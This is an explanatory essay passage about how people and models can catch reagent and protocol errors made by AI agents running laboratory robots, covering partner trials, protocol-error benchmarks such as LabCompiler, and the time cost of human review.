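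Human approval adds little if the approver sees only a price and an approve button. But when the agent is buying a reagent, approval can be the best chance to catch a wrong salt or hydrate, because the supplier's listing specifies the form and the agent's plan may not.

Only the person handling the material sees the powder, the label and the liquid. Someone who opens a jar of "copper sulfate" and finds blue crystals knows that it isn't the anhydrous powder, which is nearly white. Whoever handles the material is also the most likely to introduce an error that no later check will detect.

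### Foam at Genentech

In August 2026, Anthropic announced tests of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for agents to find and operate laboratory devices. Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature". The driver also produces a file describing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The file describes the device, so an agent couldn't learn from it that a tube contains the wrong buffer.

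At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude used the standard to run a BCA assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. It coordinated a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader, and tried different speeds for moving the liquid. Protein solutions foam easily, and bubbles caused errors. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude mistook the errors for software failures and at first responded in a way that made more foam. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the problem was physical.

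Claude had the right material but misunderstood how it behaved. This could still lead to a wrong amount, because a pipette tip that draws up foam takes in air along with the liquid. Reviewing a list of reagents and volumes would probably not have prevented the error. The people who helped were watching the experiment and knew how foam behaves.

None of the other partners' accounts mentions a wrong reagent:

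- Carnegie Mellon University ran serial dilutions to measure how a response changes with dose, about three times faster than before.
- The University of Washington had an agent watch a qPCR run and stop it at the right moment. It also coordinated plate handoffs between a robotic arm and a liquid handler.
- Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, used qPCR to study pollution in a California creek.
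- The Janelia Research Campus controlled microscopes.
- QuEra, a quantum computing company, stabilised lasers.

The lack of reported reagent errors is weak evidence that none occurred. The laser work involves no reagents, and the biology accounts are short summaries that omit how many mixtures the robots made and whether anyone checked their contents. Carnegie Mellon's dilutions would be the most informative, since a dose that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the whole curve, but Anthropic's summary includes only the gain in speed.

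### What happens when people load the robot?

Nobody seems to have published how often people load the wrong reagent for an agent. The closest figure comes from Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company and another partner in the hardware tests. The company lists loading mistakes as a likely reason for a proven protocol to fail, and says misplaced labware (plates, racks and other containers) accounts for roughly 80% of the errors involving its robotic arm.

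That figure is the share of arm errors that come from misplacement, not the probability that a person misplaces a rack. It comes from a company selling a remedy, and it doesn't cover errors in contents.

In Automata's demonstration, the arm reached for a tube rack that wasn't there. Claude used cameras to find the rack in a centrifuge and proposed moves to put it where it belonged. Automata's software then replanned and continued without an operator. The recovery could start because an empty slot causes an error. If a technician had swapped two identical-looking racks, one with the drug and one with the plain solvent, the arm would have found a rack in each place and continued without an error.

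Some loading mistakes stop the machine, and Automata's approach is promising for these. A swapped rack doesn't stop the machine, so catching it requires a barcode or a measurement of the liquid.

### How good are people at finding errors in a protocol?

Experts do surprisingly badly on tests of written protocols, though none of these tests closely matches the job of reviewing an agent's reagent list.

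OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. They wrote three questions about each, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Twelve other experts with PhDs then tried to answer. Most of them scored no higher than 36.4%, the 80th percentile, and every AI model tested at the time scored below that.

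These experts already knew that the experiment had failed, a clue that isn't available to someone reviewing a plan before the experiment is run. But the questions deliberately tested hands-on knowledge, such as how to break up tissue properly, and a wrong buffer in a list might be much easier to spot.

BioLP-Bench sets a closer task, in which the reader has to find the one change that would make a biological protocol fail and ignore harmless changes. Graduate students scored about 38% when the benchmark was new. The open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 12.5% and 25%, but they are far from the strongest available.

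Errors also survive in protocols published for others to use. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) built a checker for the Opentrons OT-2 robot and tested it on 24 protocols. They planted errors in 13 and took the other 11 from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library as correct examples. Two of those 11 turned out to reuse a pipette tip where they shouldn't. A used tip can carry traces of one liquid into another, adding a component the experiment didn't call for.

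The checker gives a language model 22 written rules, such as taking the diluent from the correct reservoir and putting a drug only in the wells meant to receive it. Once Setty and colleagues relabelled the two faulty tutorials, the best versions had an F1 score of 0.97. The test covers only errors that break one of the rules, so a reagent mistake that no rule covers could still get through.

People and models can also take turns reviewing. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) describes an audit of records that people had compiled from 73 DNA- and RNA-sequencing protocols. Claude Code compared the records with the original papers and proposed corrections, and a human curator decided on the substantive ones. The audit found that one paper had printed a primer with 57 bases, although the finished DNA required 58. A laboratory that copied the printed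 sequence into an order would have bought the wrong primer. The missing base may do little harm, but few people would notice it by eye.

### Can models do the reviewing?

Much more data exists on models as reviewers than on people. *BioProBench* (2025) tests whether models can correct planted errors, including wrong volumes and concentrations. *LABBench2* (2026) uses longer protocols and sometimes requires models to find the altered step in a document themselves.

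The most useful results are from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*. They planted one error in each of 2,000 biology protocols, 500 of each of four types. They then asked models to identify the type of error and repair the protocol. A full repair scores two points, a partial repair one and a failure none, and the average is scaled to 100.

| Type of error | Example | Claude Opus 5: type / repair | LabCompiler: type / repair |
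|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced reagent or setting | 37 °C becomes 4 °C | 79.4% / 61.2 | 85.6% / 63.9 |
| Deleted step | No step to stop a reaction before washing | 78.4% / 38.9 | 93.8% / 44.4 |
| Inconsistent steps | Reagents for a different number of samples | 54.4% / 56.2 | 66.8% / 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | "500 µL of PBS" becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer" | 47.4% / 25.3 | 64.2% / 35.3 |

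LabCompiler, Li and colleagues' own system, runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and checks each repair against the original protocol. It also uses notes it made while practising on 400 other protocols with the same four types of error. Claude Opus 5 had no such practice, which gives LabCompiler an advantage.

The low repair scores for vague instructions are partly unavoidable. When "500 µL" has been removed from the text, a reviewer can often tell that an amount is missing but not what it was. The reviewer should then ask, and LabCompiler is designed to leave such cases for a person.

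The first row mixes wrong reagents with wrong temperatures and other settings, so it doesn't give a detection rate for reagents alone. Every protocol contained an error, so the scores don't show how often a model would flag a sound one. Each false alarm takes up a person's time. *BioPRM* (2026) instructs models to judge protocols step by step and pass a step unless there is a sufficient basis for finding a substantive error.

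Li and colleagues also collected 259 errors that experts had found and corrected in protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. This shows that specialists can catch real mistakes that the writers missed, but not how many the specialists themselves overlooked, because their corrections were used as the correct answers. LabCompiler identified the type of error in 76.8% of these cases, with a repair score of 55.5. Li and colleagues gave no comparable test to people, so it is unclear whether a laboratory would do better to hire another reviewer or run another model.

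### Should a person approve every run?

Human approval is worth the effort for a small experiment. AutoLabs' largest test has 48 reactions, and a chemist can read the amounts in a few minutes. In OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed only eight to ten reactions per round to improve a method for inserting a gene into bacteria. Reactions that needed custom reagents waited until a later round, which also leaves time for someone to check the order.

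Checking Ginkgo's 29,527 mixtures with the same care, at one minute each, would take about 490 hours, or 12 full working weeks. Faster laboratories add to the checking. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. If checking one experiment takes 15 minutes, checking 100 takes 25 hours.

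Approving whole plates is more realistic. At ten minutes each, Ginkgo's 480 plates would take 80 hours to review. A reviewer could well have caught both flawed designs, since a plate containing only glucose and ribose stands out in any summary, and someone who knew the machines would have questioned a changed base buffer. But that is 40 hours of skilled work for each bad plate, and the reactions on one plate total less than 8 mL. It would also be hard to stay alert when only about one plate in 240 has a serious flaw.

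People should spend the most time checking for the mistakes that would do the most harm. A wasted screening plate is a small loss, but a wrong stock can spoil every plate made from it, and a wrong purchase can delay a project by weeks. It makes sense for a person to approve new reagents, new stocks and the first plate from any new code, then check a sample of the rest. This would have had a good chance of stopping the sugar-only plate, because the fault was in code that GPT-5 had written.

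Software can also monitor a run and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Setty and colleagues write that "no human can audit every well", so they added a webcam to their OT-2 to watch the pipette and pause the robot after a suspected failure. They project a cost of $1.63 per plate, compared with $10.33 for having a vision-language model judge every well. In live tests, the cheaper setting caught three of five short deliveries of red dye, three of five of yellow dye, and none of five of water. The more expensive setting caught only one of five with water.
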